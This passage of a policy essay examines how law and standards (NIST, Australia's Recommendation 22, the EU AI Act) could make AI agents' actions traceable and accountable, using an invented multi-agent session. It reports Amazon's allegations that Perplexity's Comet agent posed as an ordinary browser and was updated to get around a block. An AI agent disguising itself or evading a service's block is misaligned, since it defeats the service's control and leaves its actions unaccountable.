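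The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of the comments, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper had "AI".) The project is meant to produce a practical guide with worked examples. The concept paper imposes no duties, and following the guide would generally be voluntary too.

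*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by NIST staff, advises against giving agents a user's credentials, because this leaves gaps in accountability. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. It also warns about agents that run locally under a developer's account, as the planner, the coder and the tester did.

A reader commented on the post that every identity can be known and every authorisation valid while the work still departs from what the user authorised. In the invented session, for example, all three agents could have had their own credentials and permission to delete files, and the planner would still have left out the exception.

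Other official guidance has left similar gaps. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that the policy council of ACM, a professional society for computing, examined the White House's AI policy framework and the May 2026 guidance on agents from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five allied agencies. In its brief, the council found that neither fully resolves who is accountable for what agents do.

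### Australia's Recommendation 22

Both houses of Australia's parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee delivered its final report on 24 November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

As Neely (2026) paraphrases Recommendation 22 in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, when an agent carries out a task for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, legal frameworks must be able to hold that person or company accountable. A committee's recommendation has no legal force, so the government would have to act on it, and parliament would have to pass any new law.

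This recommendation is about accountability. In the paraphrase by Neely, a consultant on AI governance, it doesn't specify any records. The storage log in the invented session would arguably satisfy it, because the employee's name leads to the employer, but the log wouldn't help identify the coder. Neely concludes that because the agent is never the one on trial, the quality of the records becomes the company's own problem.

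| Rule or document | Is it binding? | What is the unit? | Would compliance name the coder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The high-risk system | Not necessarily |
| Singapore's framework | No | The agent, tied to a supervising agent or user | Yes, if each running copy has an identity and the log records it |
| NIST's concept paper | No | The agent, tied to a user | Undecided, because NIST has not settled what an agent's identity covers |
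| Australia's Recommendation 22 | No | The responsible person or company | No |

### An agent in a customer's Amazon account

These documents are mainly about what companies should do with their own agents. NIST's project, for example, leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. By contrast, a service that receives requests from someone else's agent cannot decide how that agent identifies itself. It can only refuse to deal with the agent, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* is a dispute about whether a service is allowed to do that.

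Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. A customer can sign in to Amazon in Comet and ask the agent to find and buy something. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025. It alleged that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, that Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop, and that Perplexity had released an update to get around a technical block.

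Amazon based its claims on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and on a similar California law. It argued that software shopping for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that its agent acts for the customer, with the customer's credentials and permissions, and that a user's assistant should be indistinguishable from the user. On that view, Amazon has no more right to know whether a customer used an agent than whether the customer asked a friend to click the button.

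In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based partly on who is likely to win. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, temporarily suspended the order later that month. Neither ruling settled Amazon's claims.

Chesney's reasoning has a precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook accounts with the users' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop.

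If that reasoning holds, a service that may exclude an agent altogether can presumably also admit it on condition that it identifies itself, even though the injunction did not establish a general duty for agents to do so. The main objection is that a large shop could use this power to keep out assistants that compete with its own or that ignore its advertising. That concern is serious, but a rule that let services require identification without letting them exclude competitors would address it better than letting agents pass as people.

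Having the right to insist that agents identify themselves also doesn't mean a service can check whether they do. *Back to the Future* acknowledges that services may struggle to tell an agent from a person, especially when the agent has the user's credentials. FIDO, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is looking at ways to give agents their own credentials that remain tied to a user, but the work is at an early stage.

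In the invented session, the storage service could have required the employer's agents to identify themselves. Its log might then have contained "coding agent, for employee 17" instead of just the employee's name. That would have been an improvement, because it would have ruled out the employee working by hand. It still would not have named the coder, because Amazon's complaint was about telling software from people, not one sub-agent from another.

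### A record for each agent or one accountable company

Governments that want to go further have two main options. They can require a record that identifies each agent, or they can make one person or company accountable and let them decide what to record.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. The identity and the evidence would both be checked whenever the agent performs a critical operation. An audit trail could then link each action to one agent, and a company could shut off a compromised agent without stopping the rest. In the invented session, the employer could have revoked the coder's access and let the tester continue.

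Companies also have a weak incentive to keep such records voluntarily, because a detailed trace helps a company repair its system but can also help a customer sue it. Without a legal duty, companies with a lot to hide could choose to record very little.

One argument against detailed rules is their cost. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) warns that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. The burden depends on the rule. Adding an identifier to each log entry costs very little, and Claude Code's traces already contain one for each sub-agent. Issuing a credential to every sub-agent and checking it at each critical operation would cost far more and often add little when all the agents have the same permissions.

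Detailed rules could also become outdated quickly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* makes this point about static frameworks and calls for early guidance that is updated often and isn't tied to a particular technology. For example, a law written for agents that take turns might require a numbered list of steps, which would not accurately record 20 sub-agents working at once.

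A company can comply with a rule on identities without learning what went wrong. For example, if a rule required companies to record the coder's name but not the planner's brief, a misleading explanation of the failure could look official.

Making one party accountable is simpler, and it gives that party a reason to prevent losses in whatever way works best. Neely adds that many agents don't need elaborate records. In his view, a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but not for one that spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises a customer. An agent that deletes other people's data should also keep more than a chat log.

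The weakness of this option is that the named person may have had little control over the agents. If the law allowed the employer to name the employee, the employee could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. Requiring the employee to approve every step would not solve this. *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without thinking. The company that deploys the agents should therefore normally be accountable, because it can change their permissions and pay for a loss.

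The best rule would probably combine the two options. Each session would have one accountable company. For actions that are costly or hard to reverse, that company would also have to be able to show which agent acted, which agent or person instructed it, and what the instruction was. The law could let the company choose the format of its records. A regulator could check compliance by picking a past deletion at random and asking the company to reconstruct how it happened.

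The AI Act already divides the work of logging between providers and deployers. Article 12 requires the system to be capable of logging, which the provider has to build in, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep the logs that are under its control. If the same division applied to coding agents, providers would have to include a separate identifier for each sub-agent and a way to save complete briefs, so small companies would not have to build these themselves. If providers turned these features on by default, a private user with 20 sub-agents at home would at least have a usable record, though the user should be able to delete it.
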